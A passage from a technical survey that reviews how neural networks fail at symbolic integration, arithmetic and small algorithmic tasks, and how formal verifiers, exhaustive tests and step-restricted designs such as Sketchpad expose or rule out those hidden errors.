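| k₁x⁴² | k₁x⁴³/43 | 45.5% | 6.1% | 0% |
| k₁exp(k₂x) | (k₁/k₂)exp(k₂x) | 30.3% | 20.8% | 15.4% |
| k₁sin(k₂x) | −(k₁/k₂)cos(k₂x) | 29.7% | 19.6% | 6.6% |
| k₁cos(k₂x) | (k₁/k₂)sin(k₂x) | 28.2% | 20.7% | 10.6% |
| k₁tan(k₂x) | −(k₁/k₂)ln(cos(k₂x)) | 24.2% | 17.4% | 13.9% |

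The network integrates 26x⁴² correctly but gives 8x⁴³ for 88x⁴², where the answer is 88x⁴³/43. The failure rates for this function match 45 and 6 failures out of 99 coefficients. The network was not much more reliable on problems from the validation set, which resemble the training data. When Welleck and colleagues multiplied formulas it had solved by a random integer up to 100, its first choice was wrong 16.3 percent of the time.

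Checking errors explain little of these results. SymPy, the algebra program that compares the derivative of the model's answer with the problem, sometimes fails to show that two equal formulas are equal, which would inflate the failure rate. But Welleck and colleagues left out hyperbolic functions, where this happened most, and nearly always counted an answer as correct if SymPy ran out of time.

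SAGGA found failures on even simpler problems. The integral of a constant k is kx, and the network gets −103 right. For −104 it writes

x² + 2x − (x + 25)²,

which simplifies to −48x − 625. For −33 it writes x² + x − (x + 16)², which simplifies to −31x − 256. Since −33 is well within the usual range of sizes, the size of the number can't be the whole explanation.

Each of these strange answers would be correct if one integer were changed. With 53 in place of 25, the first expression would simplify to −104x − 2809, which is a valid integral of −104. With 17 in place of 16, the second would be a valid integral of −33. The network seems to have produced a roundabout form that can give the right answer, but got the arithmetic for its constants wrong. Welleck and colleagues suggest that the simple rule is hard for the network to follow because these long outputs differ so much from it. The habit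 may come from the backward generator, which has no leaf above 5 and so would often reach a large constant by differentiating a long expression.

### A missing division rule, or too few examples?

Welleck and colleagues conclude from the table that the network has not fully learned to divide one coefficient by the other, but division may not be the difficulty. To integrate 17cos(83x), the network only has to copy 17 and 83 into a fraction, since 17/83 is already in lowest terms. A reducible fraction such as 30/39 would pass the check without being reduced. The network also copies coefficients without error when it integrates k₁ln(k₂x).

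The wrong answers suggest another explanation. For 34cos(77x), the network writes sin(77x), which is the integral of 77cos(77x). For 53x⁴², it writes an expression equal to x⁴³ + 1, which is an integral of 43x⁴². Both times it has the right kind of function and the right number inside it, but it answers as if the coefficient in front were the one that differentiation would produce. The backward generator makes 77cos(77x) whenever it differentiates sin(77x), while to make 34cos(77x) it has to start from the more complicated 34sin(77x)/77. The odd-base Collatz networks made a similar kind of mistake. But a few examples can't establish that this is the usual error here, and the network's answer to 17cos(83x), sin(83x)/17, doesn't fit.

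The specific number inside the cosine may matter too. In the published examples with a single cosine, the network failed when that number was 19, 37, 41, 47, 77 or 83, and succeeded when it was 18, 39, 58, 82 or 84. All the failures except 77 are primes, and none of the successes are. A generator that builds numbers from integers up to 5 probably reaches products more often than primes. If so, "between 1 and 100" is too coarse a description of what the training data covered. This is only a hint from about a dozen chosen examples, but Welleck and colleagues released all their predictions, so it would be easy to check.

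Their explanation is close to undersampling. The space of formulas is so large that even a huge training set contains few examples of any one type, such as k₁cos(k₂x), and many rules fit those few examples. They suspect that training does not necessarily favor the simplest of these rules. They did not retrain the network, so the question remains open. One could add cosines with half of the 9,801 possible pairs of coefficients below 100 to the training data, retrain the network, and test it on the other half. Success would mean that the original data contained too few examples to teach the rule.

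### Sums of problems the network can solve

The integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, so a network that has learned this rule and can integrate two formulas separately should be able to integrate their sum. Welleck and colleagues tested the network on sums of formulas that it integrates correctly, with 1,000 sums in each test. The table shows how often its first choice was wrong.

| Formulas added | Two | Three | Four |
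|---|---|---|---|
| Functions with coefficients below 100 | 29.2% | 61.0% | 60.0% |
| Powers of x | 84.9% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Problems from the validation set | 15.0% | 43.6% | 79.2% |

For example, the network integrates x²⁰⁹ and x⁷⁶⁴ correctly on their own, but for their sum it outputs x²⁰⁵/205, which omits one term and gets the other wrong.

The 84.9 percent figure mixes the difficulty of applying the addition rule with that of handling large numbers. The exponents (or, for roots of x, their denominators) went up to 1,000, and most numbers of that size are rare in the training data. The result for sums of two functions with coefficients below 100 is a better test of the addition rule. Part of the rise on validation problems may also come from the size of the formulas, since a sum of four can have more than the 15 operations that the network trained on.

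Training on more sums can't completely fix the problem, because the functions in the test give about 1.2 billion different pairs with coefficients below 100, about 15 times the number of training problems. The network must already have something like an addition rule, because it gets about 70 percent of these sums right and its training set can contain only a small fraction of them. It also does well when the added term is familiar. When Welleck and colleagues added eˣ to validation problems that the network had solved, it failed on only 3.3 percent of the results.

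So the model has probably learned the rule but applies it unreliably when both terms contain unusual numbers. The terms seem to interfere with one another. If they failed independently, a 15 percent failure rate for two validation problems would imply about 22 percent for three and 28 percent for four. The actual rates are much higher, though formula size may account for some of the difference.

### Model errors and search errors

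Beam search discards most partial answers, so it can miss the network's most probable answer. When it returns a wrong answer, the search is at fault if the network gives the correct answer a higher probability than the one returned. If the correct answer has a lower probability, the network is at fault, and a better search would not put the correct answer first.

To separate the two, Welleck and colleagues increased the number of candidates to 500 on simple problems of the form k₁exp(k₂x). When none of the 500 was correct, the network still gave its top candidate an average probability of 0.94, and all 500 together covered 99.4 percent of the total probability. Any correct answer outside the list had at most the remaining 0.6 percent, so it could hardly have been more probable than the top candidate. When the list did contain a correct answer, it was often near the bottom, where probabilities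 were around four in a million.

A second test used forward validation problems, which have a known correct answer. In 91.6 percent of cases where the network's first choice was wrong, the network scored the known answer below that choice. When all ten candidates were wrong, it scored the known answer below the last of them 65.2 percent of the time. These percentages may somewhat overstate the share of failures caused by the network, because an integral can take many equivalent forms and the network might score another correct form above the known answer. The first test avoids most of this problem, since the 0.6 percent includes every form not on the list.

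Checking a long list of candidates can still keep the network's errors from reaching the user. With 500 candidates, the failure rate on k₁cos(k₂x) fell to 0.1 percent. Thousands of fractions have a numerator and denominator below 100, so the network must have some information about the right coefficient, even when it ranks a wrong one higher. But checking is slow on harder problems. For 3,000 sums of powers, checking took about five minutes with one candidate each and over two hours with 50, and at least 70 percent of the problems remained unsolved.

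### Leaving the arithmetic to a symbolic engine

All these results come from one set of weights from 2019, so they don't show how much the failures would vary between seeds or how current systems would perform. Later researchers mostly stopped using the network to produce the whole answer.

Ünsal, Gehr and Vechev (2024), in *AlphaIntegrator*, trained a transformer with 10 million parameters to choose the next step instead. The transformer selects part of the formula, a rule such as substitution or integration by parts, and any settings the rule needs. A conventional program, the symbolic engine, carries out the step and returns the new formula. This repeats until no integral sign is left. The network can pick a useless step, but it can't make an arithmetic mistake. The rules for splitting sums and taking out constant factors are built into the engine.

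Ünsal and colleagues repeated part of the test on simple functions. The table shows the failure rates they report for both systems.

| Problem | Network that writes the integral | AlphaIntegrator |
|---|---|---|
| k₁x⁴² | 6.1% | 0.4% |
| k₁exp(k₂x) | 20.8% | 6.2% |
| k₁sin(k₂x) | 19.6% | 0.2% |
| k₁cos(k₂x) | 20.7% | 0.0% |
| k₁tan(k₂x) | 17.4% | 14.1% |
| Solved validation problem times k | 5.8% | 0.1% |

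The comparison is not quite fair to either network. The older network's figures come from Welleck and colleagues' published results, which used coefficients up to 100 and ten candidates. AlphaIntegrator's coefficients went only up to 50, which makes its test easier, but its beam search kept only five candidates. Ünsal and colleagues did not test sums or large coefficients.

Failures on sines and cosines almost disappeared with AlphaIntegrator, although the random formulas behind its training data contained no integer above 10. Ünsal and colleagues think the main reason is that their network only has to recognize a pattern, copy part of the formula and choose an action. The improvement supports the view that the older network recognized these problems but mishandled the coefficients. However, the comparison is not controlled, because the training data and the architecture changed too. Tangents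 were an exception, with 14.1 percent still failing. Since the engine does the arithmetic, those failures must come from the choice of steps.

Shafiq, England and Zaidi (2026), in *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra*, found few studies that replace an algebra algorithm with a network. Most use the network to guide an existing algorithm, so a bad prediction slows the algorithm down but never produces a wrong formula. In one project they describe, networks choose among the 12 integration methods in the algebra system Maple. *Tree-Based Deep Learning for Ranking Symbolic Integration Algorithms* (2025) addresses a similar problem.

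The survey also gives a reason to distrust the original test scores. According to an analysis that Shafiq and colleagues cite, up to 74 percent of the 2019 test formulas differed from a training formula only in a constant or a sign. A score near 100 percent on such a test shows that the network can integrate familiar formulas with the constants that its generators usually produce, but it is much weaker evidence that the network can integrate a cosine with an unusual pair of coefficients. Other researchers have since built generators, based on classical integration algorithms, that produce more varied integrals.

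Guided systems can also fail on unfamiliar problems. The networks that chose among Maple's methods did well on generated formulas but did not beat Maple's fixed order on an independent set of test problems. Shafiq and colleagues note that large language models write out the steps of an integration themselves, with nothing to check that each step is correct. The survey covers neither SAGGA nor AlphaIntegrator and reports no attempt to repeat the coefficient and sum tests on a newer network that writes integrals directly.

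## Learned programs checked by a formal verifier

Unlike a genetic search, a formal verifier can show that no failures remain, at least for inputs up to some length, if the network is simple enough to translate into logic. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) designed such a network by restricting every component of a transformer so that software can convert the trained network into equivalent Python code. They call the result a Transformer Program.

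### From trained weights to Python

In an ordinary transformer, the signals at each position overlap in one long list of numbers. A Transformer Program stores separate named variables instead. At each position it starts with the token and the position number, and every component reads certain variables and adds a new one:

- A categorical attention head has a matching rule, such as "at position 5, look at position 4". It copies a value from the nearest position that fits the rule, or from the start of the sequence if none does.
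- A numerical attention head adds up a value over all the positions that fit its rule. If that value is always 1, the total is a count.
- A feed-forward layer is a lookup table. Friedman and colleagues let each table read two variables.
- A classifier gives each possible answer a score, which is a weighted sum of the variables, and picks the answer with the highest score.

Gradient descent can't adjust all-or-nothing choices, so early in training each head reads a weighted mixture of variables. Lowering a setting called the temperature during training concentrates the weight on one option. The conversion to Python then keeps only the most likely option for each choice.

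The code is readable but not short or obvious. The best sorting program has 1,503 lines before simplification. In another sorting program, one attention head looks for a 1 when the program fills the first places of the sorted list and for a 4 when it fills later ones, a rule of thumb that no textbook sorting method uses.

### How the verifier searches

Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, trained Transformer Programs on nine tasks and searched them for errors with an existing verifier. (This is a different Lee from the one who studied self-training. Quirke also worked on the fixed-length adders.) The search works as follows:

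1. The researcher states the task as a condition. For sorting, the output must contain the same values as the input, in ascending order.
2. The verifier translates the trained weights into logical constraints, fixes the input length and the allowed symbols, and adds the requirement that the output break the condition.
3. Z3, a program that solves logical and arithmetical formulas, looks for an input that meets all these constraints.
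4. If Z3 finds one, the verifier runs the extracted Python code on it. The input counts as a counterexample only if the code's answer is wrong. Otherwise the verifier excludes that input and searches again, up to 20 times.

If Z3 proves that no such input exists, the program is correct on every input of that length, provided that the translation is faithful and the condition is complete. The condition for frequency ranking was incomplete. The program lists the distinct values from most to least common and breaks ties by first appearance, but the verifier did not check the order of ties. The errors it found are real, but finding none would not have proved that program correct.

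The method handles only small domains. In the double histogram task, the answer at each position is the number of distinct values that occur as often as the value there. For inputs of length six, one query took 5,923 seconds. For length seven, Z3 had not finished after eight hours, so Lee and colleagues ran the program on all 279,936 inputs instead. Testing every input was probably the better choice for length six too, since there are only 46,656.

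### Right tokens and wrong answers

Earlier studies of Transformer Programs reported token accuracy, the share of individual output tokens that are correct. Lee and colleagues also measured exact-match accuracy. The table gives both measures for the best model from their initial training runs, then the results for the best model after they changed the data or the training. In the bracket tasks, the program labels every prefix of a string as balanced, incomplete or invalid. "Hints" are letters that mark each digit's place.

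| Task | Token accuracy | Exact match | Exact match after changes | Shortest or first error found after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100% | 100% | 100% | none up to 7 values |
| Sorting | 100% | 100% | 100% | none up to 6 values |
| Reversal | 99.96% | 99.79% | 99.79% | 3 values |
| Brackets, one type | 99.89% | 98.60% | 98.60% | 15 brackets |
| Brackets, two types | 99.35% | 95.75% | 96.50% | 15 brackets |
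| Double histogram | 98.41% | 97.45% | 100% | none up to 7 values |
| Frequency ranking | 82.89% | 16.45% | 57.60% | 2 values |
| Addition | 75.12% | 2.73% | 76.30% | one-digit numbers |
| Addition with hints | 91.52% | 39.66% | 84.22% | one-digit plus two-digit number |

The gap is largest for frequency ranking and addition. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because token accuracy on these tasks also counts the filler symbols after the answer, which are probably easy to predict.

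Exact match on a random sample can also miss errors. The reversal program scored 99.79 percent but turns 3, 1, 3 into 3, 3, 3. The original histogram and sorting programs both scored 100 percent, but the verifier found an error in each.

### A count of seven with no label for it

In the histogram task, the program must replace each value with the number of times it occurs, so 1, 5, 1, 2 becomes 2, 1, 2, 1. When the input was seven copies of 4, the original program wrote 6 at every position instead of 7.

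The code shows that the error comes from the classifier. A numerical head matches every 4 and correctly returns a count of seven. The classifier, however, can choose only among labels taken from the training answers, which ran from one to six, so no setting of its weights could have produced the right answer.

Six symbols can form 335,922 inputs of one to seven values, and the correct answer is seven for only six of them. A random sample of 20,000 inputs will usually contain none of those six.

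The missing label doesn't explain every error. Lee and colleagues ran another model of the same design on the whole domain, and it failed on 42 inputs: all six that contain a value seven times, and 36 of the 216 that contain a value six times, even though the label six was available. That is about one input in 8,000, so a test of 2,000 inputs drawn uniformly at random from the domain would miss all 42 about 78 percent of the time.

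After retraining on enriched data in which 45 percent of the examples had large counts, the models from all five seeds were correct on all 335,922 inputs. This is unusually strong evidence of undersampling because the test covered every input in the domain.

The repaired program still uses more than the count itself to choose its answer. For seven copies of 4, it counts seven at each position and then adds those counts to get 49. The count of seven favors the answer six, but the total favors seven by more, so seven wins by 67.8 to 54.4. The original programs contained the same operations but had a different label and different weights.

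### A ranking error traced through the code

For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the correct frequency ranking is 4, 3, 1. The original program answers 4, 4, 1. One of its numerical heads contains this rule:

```
elif position in {1, 2}:
    return token == "4"
```

At the first two answer positions, the head therefore counts the 4s and correctly gets four. The classifier multiplies this count by a learned weight for each possible answer, about −2.15 for the answer 3 and −0.36 for the answer 4. The scores at the second position are:

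| | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All other contributions | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| Contribution of the count | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

Without the count, 3 would narrowly win. With it, 4 wins easily.

The classifier uses the same weights at every position, so this count favors 4 over 3 by the same amount in first place, where 4 is correct, as in second, where 3 is correct. To get both right, the program needs another variable that indicates that 4 is already taken or that 3 ranks second, and it has to outweigh the count.

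Lee and colleagues next trained a larger model on more data, aiming for 40 percent of examples to have at least three values tied for most common. This model answers 4, 1, 1. This time a head correctly counts two 3s, but the classifier turns that count into a penalty of 8.129 for the answer 3 and a bonus of 2.142 for the answer 1. The model also nearly repeats the old mistake, since 4 scores only 0.005 below 1.

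The enrichment did not target this kind of input, whose counts of four, two and one contain no tie, so its failure here is weak evidence that more data of the right kind wouldn't help. The rise in exact-match accuracy from 16 to 58 percent is also hard to interpret, because the test set changed along with the training set and the 58 percent is the model's score before conversion to code.

The trace doesn't establish that the program counts but lacks a step that ranks. Each program has 96 components and more than 2,000 lines of code, and Lee and colleagues traced only a few of the components. The program might contain a ranking variable that other variables outweigh. Subtracting the count's term from the final score doesn't ablate the count, because the count also feeds later components.

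### Addition of one- and two-digit numbers

For addition, Lee and colleagues changed how often each combination of operand lengths appeared, so that 55 percent of sums had two two-digit numbers and 25 percent had two one-digit numbers. Exact-match accuracy rose from 2.73 to 58.48 percent on plain addition and from 39.66 to 65.20 percent on addition with hints. The new mix of lengths may not explain the whole gain, because they also raised the number of examples from 20,000 to 50,000 and, for plain addition, enlarged the variables. Larger models and different training times produced the final scores in the earlier table.

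The remaining errors are unlikely to come from undersampling. Without leading zeros, there are only 10,000 possible sums of this size, so 50,000 examples cover nearly all of them. Each sum of two one-digit numbers would appear about a hundred times, yet the verifier found one that the final program gets wrong. Long carries don't explain the errors either, because the program answers 31 for 19 + 22, which needs only one carry.

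The conversion to discrete choices is a more likely cause. Partway through training, one addition model scored 90.5 percent while its heads still read mixtures of variables, but the Python program extracted at that point got only 14.2 percent of answers right. With further training, the model adapted to sharper choices but ended at 56.1 percent. In the double histogram task, all five seeds exceeded 99.89 percent at some point, then finished at 32, 77, 92, 97 and 100 percent. The data didn't change during these runs, so a lack of examples can't explain the drops in accuracy.

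### Expressing, finding and confirming a solution

Lee and colleagues separate three requirements: the architecture must be able to express a correct program, training must find it, and someone must be able to verify it. They tested the first by writing correct programs by hand for seven of the tasks. The table applies this distinction to each kind of failure.

| Task | Can the architecture express it? | Does training find it? | What did checking confirm? | Likely cause of failure |
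|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | yes | in five of five retrained runs | correct on 335,922 inputs | undersampling |
| Double histogram | yes | in one of five | correct up to seven values | loss as choices become discrete |
| Sorting | yes | in one of about 30 | correct on 19,530 inputs | unreliable training |
| Brackets | yes, with six layers | no | errors at the trained length | unreliable training |
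| Addition | yes, with four layers and padded numbers | no | errors even on one-digit sums | partly data, then training |
| Frequency ranking | unclear at the trained size | no | errors from two values up | unsettled |

Adding hard examples doesn't always help a model learn to sort. The original models failed on an average of 11 inputs out of 19,530, including lists such as six 3s. Training on extra examples with many repeated values fixed all five lists of six identical values but raised the average to 48 failures. Lee and colleagues suspect that the repeated hard examples displaced other inputs from the training set. When they kept a varied base of examples and added hard ones, the model from one seed made no errors, but the model from another failed on 68 inputs. They checked the perfect model on all 19,530 inputs, so its score doesn't depend on a lucky choice of test cases, but the training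 method is still unreliable across seeds.

The handwritten program for brackets needs six layers, and the first models had at most four. Adding layers did not help with one bracket type and barely helped with two, which suggests that depth was not the obstacle.

The handwritten ranking program relies on a lookup table that reads the counts and first positions of all the values at once. This table has roughly Nⱽ entries for inputs of length N and V symbols, or about 260,000 for N = 8 and V = 6. If the trained models kept Friedman and colleagues' limit of two variables per table, a table over nine categories would have only 81 entries. A correct ranking program might still exist with tables that small, but the handwritten program doesn't show that one does.

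Friedman and colleagues tested the second requirement more directly on reversal, which a program with two layers and one head per layer can solve. Starting from random weights, their networks got about 24 percent of tokens right. When they set the attention rules and the lookup table's inputs by hand and trained the rest, three runs reached 99.9, 99.9 and 80.8 percent. When they started any one of three parts of the attention rules from random values instead, accuracy fell to between 14 and 44 percent. Training failed to find the attention rules, even though a correct set existed and the data were sufficient to learn the rest.

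### Proofs for every length

Each Z3 query covers only one input length. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) removes that limit for C-RASP, a simpler language whose programs count earlier positions that satisfy a condition and compare the counts. For example, a program for balanced brackets checks that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and that the two counts are equal at the end.

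Jiang and colleagues translate such programs into Lustre, a language for embedded controllers that process endless streams of data. An existing checker, Kind2, can then prove that two programs agree on inputs of every length, or return an input where they differ. No method can decide this for every pair of programs, so Kind2 sometimes runs out of time.

They also automate the repair that Lee and colleagues did by hand. A search makes small random edits to a program until it fits a set of examples. Kind2 then compares the program with a correct reference program, and any counterexample it finds becomes an example for the next round. Using only the original examples, the search found a bracket program with 99.5 percent accuracy on new strings. With Kind2 checking each result, it found a program exactly equivalent to the reference after 21 rounds and about 70 seconds. The combined method worked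 for 15 of 18 languages within a 300-second limit.

The loop needs a correct program to compare against, so it is mainly useful for finding a smaller correct program. When given only examples and a partial specification, it succeeded on 11 of the 18 languages. The search builds its programs directly rather than extracting them from trained transformers, so its proofs don't show what any particular network computes.

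### Why ordinary transformers may differ

Several of these failures come from the constraints. An ordinary transformer never has to convert mixtures into single choices, so it can't lose accuracy that way. In Friedman and colleagues' tests, ordinary transformers did better on most tasks, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. The exceptions were the histogram tasks, perhaps because Transformer Programs have counting built in. A clean repair like the histogram one may therefore be easier in Transformer Programs than in ordinary transformers.

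The constraints also rule out errors that ordinary networks make. A categorical head attends to exactly one position, so irrelevant tokens can't dilute its attention as they can in the flip-flop task.

Verification is harder to transfer to transformers with ordinary attention, which multiplies one unknown quantity by another and so produces formulas that solvers handle badly. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) studied the simple task of choosing the closing quotation mark or bracket that matches an opening one. Even for this task, translating small parts of a GPT-2-sized network directly into formulas was impractical.

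Somani first looked for a small set of components that could do the task alone. One set for brackets was right on all 256 prompts used to select it but on only 247 of 256 new ones. A later set for quotation marks got one of 512 new prompts wrong. He then replaced a learned attention head with a short symbolic rule, retrained only that head's weights, and verified the resulting quotation-mark circuit on a list of 1,280 prompts.

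That proof covers the rebuilt circuit, not the original network. When Somani disabled the two attention heads he had first selected in that network, it still answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly, so it had another way to close most of the quotation marks.

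## Binary-addition checkers that pass validation and still err

A formal verifier works from a network's weights, but people who test a network usually have only its answers. In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) prove that it can take an enormous number of right answers to establish that a network is right on every input. They then look for hidden errors in trained transformers.

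Each checker takes a triple (a, b, z), where a and b are n-bit binary numbers and z is a proposed sum with n + 1 bits. It should accept the triple if z = a + b and reject it otherwise. With 2-bit numbers, a correct checker accepts (10, 01, 011), because 2 + 1 = 3, and rejects (10, 01, 111), because 2 + 1 is not 7. There are 2³ⁿ⁺¹ possible triples, or 128 for n = 2 and about 2.1 billion for n = 10.

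### One extra gate

A threshold gate multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold. Two such gates can check any sum. Let Δ = z − a − b and M = 2ⁿ⁺¹, which always exceeds Δ.

1. The first gate outputs q = 1 if Δ ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise.
2. The output gate accepts if Δ − Mq ≥ 0.

For a correct sum, the score Δ − Mq is exactly 0. If z is too small, Δ is already negative. If z is too large, subtracting M makes the score negative.

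Now pick a value for the first number, say a = 10, and add a third gate that outputs t = 1 for that value only. (It subtracts the second bit of a from the first and checks that the result is 1.) The output gate now accepts if

Δ − Mq + Mt ≥ 0.

The old score is always at least 1 − M, so adding M makes it positive. The new circuit accepts every triple that starts with a = 10, including 2 + 1 = 7, and makes no errors for any other a.

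There is one faulty circuit like this for each value of a, so 2ⁿ in all. Each test example contains only one value of a, so it can expose at most one faulty circuit. Ruling them all out therefore takes at least 2ⁿ examples, and 2ⁿ are enough if each value of a appears once with a wrong z. For n = 2, the four false sums 0 + 0 = 1, 1 + 0 = 0, 2 + 1 = 7 and 3 + 3 = 5 suffice.

| Bits per number | Possible triples | Faulty circuits (and examples needed) | Errors made by each |
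|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 4 | 28 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 8 | 120 |
| 8 | 33.6 million | 256 | 130,816 |
| 10 | 2.1 billion | 1,024 | 2.1 million |
| 12 | 137 billion | 4,096 | 33.6 million |

At these lengths, the faulty circuits are fairly easy to detect. Each errs on about one triple in 2ⁿ, so for n = 10, testing roughly 10,000 random triples gives a 95 percent chance of exposing all 1,024 faulty circuits.

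The argument is much stronger if the extra gate can respond to all three numbers, because every triple then has a faulty circuit that errs only on that triple. Ruling out all of these circuits requires testing the whole domain, which contains 128 examples for n = 2 and 2.1 billion for n = 10.

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove this for every function that threshold circuits with two or more layers can compute. They call a set of examples a certificate if every candidate that gets them all right is also right on every other input. The size of the certificate depends on which candidates are allowed. For example, one function of 10 bits outputs 1 when exactly one bit is 1 or all ten are. Among circuits with at most two gates, 67 examples certify it. If a third gate is allowed, the certificate needs all 1,024 inputs.

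Transformers have the same problem. Adding one attention head in the last layer and six numbers at each position is enough to build a faulty copy of any transformer. The new head attends to positions that don't match the chosen pattern whenever there are any. If every position matches, it attends to those and sends a signal that overrides the answer. The proof assumes idealized attention that puts all its weight on the highest-scoring positions.

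These results show which networks can exist but not which ones training produces, and there is no obvious reason why gradient descent would build a gate for one arbitrary pattern. Tolerating a small fixed error rate also sharply reduces the number of examples needed, because the usual calculation for rare classes then applies. But an error rate of one in a thousand still allows two million errors on 10-bit triples.

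### 150 transformers at each length

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained four-layer transformers with about 205,000 parameters to check sums of 8-, 10- and 12-bit numbers. They held out a quarter of all operand pairs for a final test. Each pair of n-bit numbers gives n + 2 examples: the correct sum, and every version of it with one bit flipped.

The networks were trained to output the accept-or-reject label and also to predict, without access to z, each column's sum and carry and the bits of the true answer. A network decides whether to accept by comparing its predicted bits with z, so each checker is an adder followed by a comparison.

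Every 500 training steps, the researchers tested the network on 20,000 pairs from the training data and 20,000 validation pairs (3,277 at 8 bits). They accepted it only if it made no errors on either set, which at 10 bits means 480,000 right answers in a row. They then ran 150 accepted networks for each bit length on all the held-out examples.

| Bits per number | Held-out examples | Networks with errors | Errors per faulty network | Different examples missed |
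|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 163,840 | 1 of 150 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 3,145,728 | 10 of 150 | 1 to 29 (median 5) | 72 |
| 12 | 58,720,256 | 44 of 150 | 1 to 292 (median 15.5) | 2,515 |

The number of faulty networks rises steeply with length, partly because the test set grows about 19-fold with each two-bit increase, so rarer errors show up. The error rate only about doubles each time, from 0.08 per million answers at 8 bits to 0.15 at 10 bits and about 0.3 at 12 bits.

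More networks may be faulty than the table shows, because the final test left out the training and validation pairs and any proposed sums with more than one wrong bit.

The networks' errors are consistent with a carefully run validation. An error-free check of 20,000 random pairs still allows for errors on up to about 39 of the held-out pairs at 10 bits and 629 at 12, and no network exceeded those limits. The stopping rule may have slightly increased the number of errors, though, because each network was tested every 500 steps and accepted the first time it passed, which may have been by luck.

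In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers accepted 10-bit networks at 99.9 percent accuracy, and 63 of 150 made errors on the held-out set. A stricter standard reduces such failures but doesn't eliminate them, since 11 of the 98 networks with no validation errors also erred on the held-out set.

### How many would survive a random test

A random sample of 10,000 held-out examples, about as many as AdderBoard's official test contains, would on average reveal no errors in 9.8 of the ten faulty 10-bit networks and about 43 of the 44 faulty 12-bit networks. If a 10-bit network has only one error, a million random examples would still miss it 68 percent of the time.

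Back de Luca and Fountoulakis calculate that 3,010,601 random examples, or 95.7 percent of the held-out set, are needed for a 95 percent chance of exposing an error in every one of the ten 10-bit networks. Ten well-chosen examples would be enough, one for each network, and 40 would expose errors in all 44 of the 12-bit networks. But choosing those examples requires already knowing where the errors are.

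To see whether a structured test might do better, the researchers tried a simple one containing all the correct sums and the sums with one of the three highest bits flipped. At 10 bits, this subset is a third of the held-out examples and contains 65 of the 72 errors. At 12 bits, it is 29 percent of the examples and contains 80 percent of the errors. Sampling from it still takes many tests, because some networks have only one error there, and finding that error with 95 percent probability means testing 95 percent of the subset. One faulty 12-bit network has no errors in the subset.

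The high bits do seem to cause more errors, but the concentration there is also weaker than those percentages suggest. If a network gets one bit of the true sum wrong, it should make two errors: rejecting the correct sum and accepting the version with that bit flipped. The first error always falls in the subset. So even if the wrong bits were spread evenly across the columns, the subset would contain about 64 percent of the errors at 10 bits and 62 percent at 12. Not all errors come in such pairs, since some networks made only one error.

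### Carries or scattered errors?

Only the high bits can receive a carry from far away, but the error counts don't support the explanation that these networks lack a step for long carries. The longest carry chain in a 10-bit sum starts in the units column and passes through nine columns whose bits sum to one. Of the million or so operand pairs, 512 contain this chain, including about 360 in the training data and 128 in the held-out set. A network that failed on all of them would make at least 128 errors, and the worst network made 29. At 12 bits, it would make at least about 512, and the worst made 292. Validation would probably have caught such a network, because 20,000 random 10-bit pairs contain about ten of these chains.

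The networks also fail on different inputs. No two of the ten faulty 10-bit networks share an error, and neither do any two in a group of 40 of the 44 faulty 12-bit networks. If all the 10-bit errors had fallen on the longest carry chains, we would expect about eight overlaps by chance. A slight weakness on moderately long chains is harder to rule out, because about 10,000 held-out 10-bit pairs contain a chain through five or more columns, and ten networks could easily make a few errors each among those without overlapping. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis did not sort the errors by carry length, which would be the obvious next check.

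Sporadic errors are the most likely explanation. Training supervised every carry directly, and the networks get almost all sums right, including most or all of those with the longest chains. A gap in the training data is less likely. All the networks of a given length used the same split, so a gap would tend to make many of them fail on the same sums.

More training might still reduce the errors. If training ended with the learning-rate schedule, after 80,000 updates of about 500 examples each, a 12-bit network was trained on at most a quarter of its 164 million training examples, while a 10-bit network could have gone through its training set more than four times. Nobody has retrained these networks on the examples they missed. Because the missed examples differ between networks, a list of one network's errors would probably help little in retraining another.

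### A finite check that covers every length

Testing whole sums cannot cover every case, because there are infinitely many. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) avoids this problem by limiting what a network can access at each step of a written calculation.

The network is Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model that takes images and text, with 10.2 million added weights that Mohsenvand trained for arithmetic. An ordinary program, the runtime, lays out the problem on a grid of cells. At each step it gives the network a symbol for the current operation and a picture of three cells, called a view. The network outputs the result of that step, such as a digit and a carry, and the runtime writes it on the grid. No other information passes from one step to the next.

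In addition, the three cells hold the incoming carry and the two digits of a column. For 555+446, the steps are:

| Column | Carry | Digits | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | blank | 5, 6 | 11 |
| Tens | 1 | 5, 4 | 10 |
| Hundreds | 1 | 5, 4 | 10 |
| Thousands | 1 | blank, blank | 1 |

The network receives identical input at the tens and hundreds columns. A carry through a thousand such columns would only repeat that input a thousand times.

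The carry cell can be blank or 1, and each digit cell can be blank or any of ten digits, so addition has 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 views. Multiplication has 1,553, subtraction has 242, and estimating and correcting quotient digits adds 409, for a total of 2,446. These views are also enough for square roots and greatest common divisors.

Mohsenvand checked all 2,446 views in 3.5 minutes on a laptop, and the network was right on every one. These views leave no unseen cases to get wrong, so the test is useful even though the network trained on them, which would normally make it nearly worthless. Random sums would have been a poor substitute because nine sums of 4 to 1,024 digits used only 202 of the 242 addition views.

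A short induction proves that this covers every length. If the grid is correct after some number of steps, the next view is one that a correct calculation would produce. The network is right on all such views, so the grid is still correct one step later. The converse also holds if the runtime never turns two different outputs into the same grid. In that case, a single wrong answer on a view that some correct calculation reaches makes that calculation incorrect.

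### Why the steps must not see earlier steps

If each step could also use the earlier steps, as when a language model writes out its reasoning, no finite set of tests would be enough to rule out errors. Mohsenvand proves this by showing how to construct a network that passes every test in any given finite set but fails on a longer calculation.

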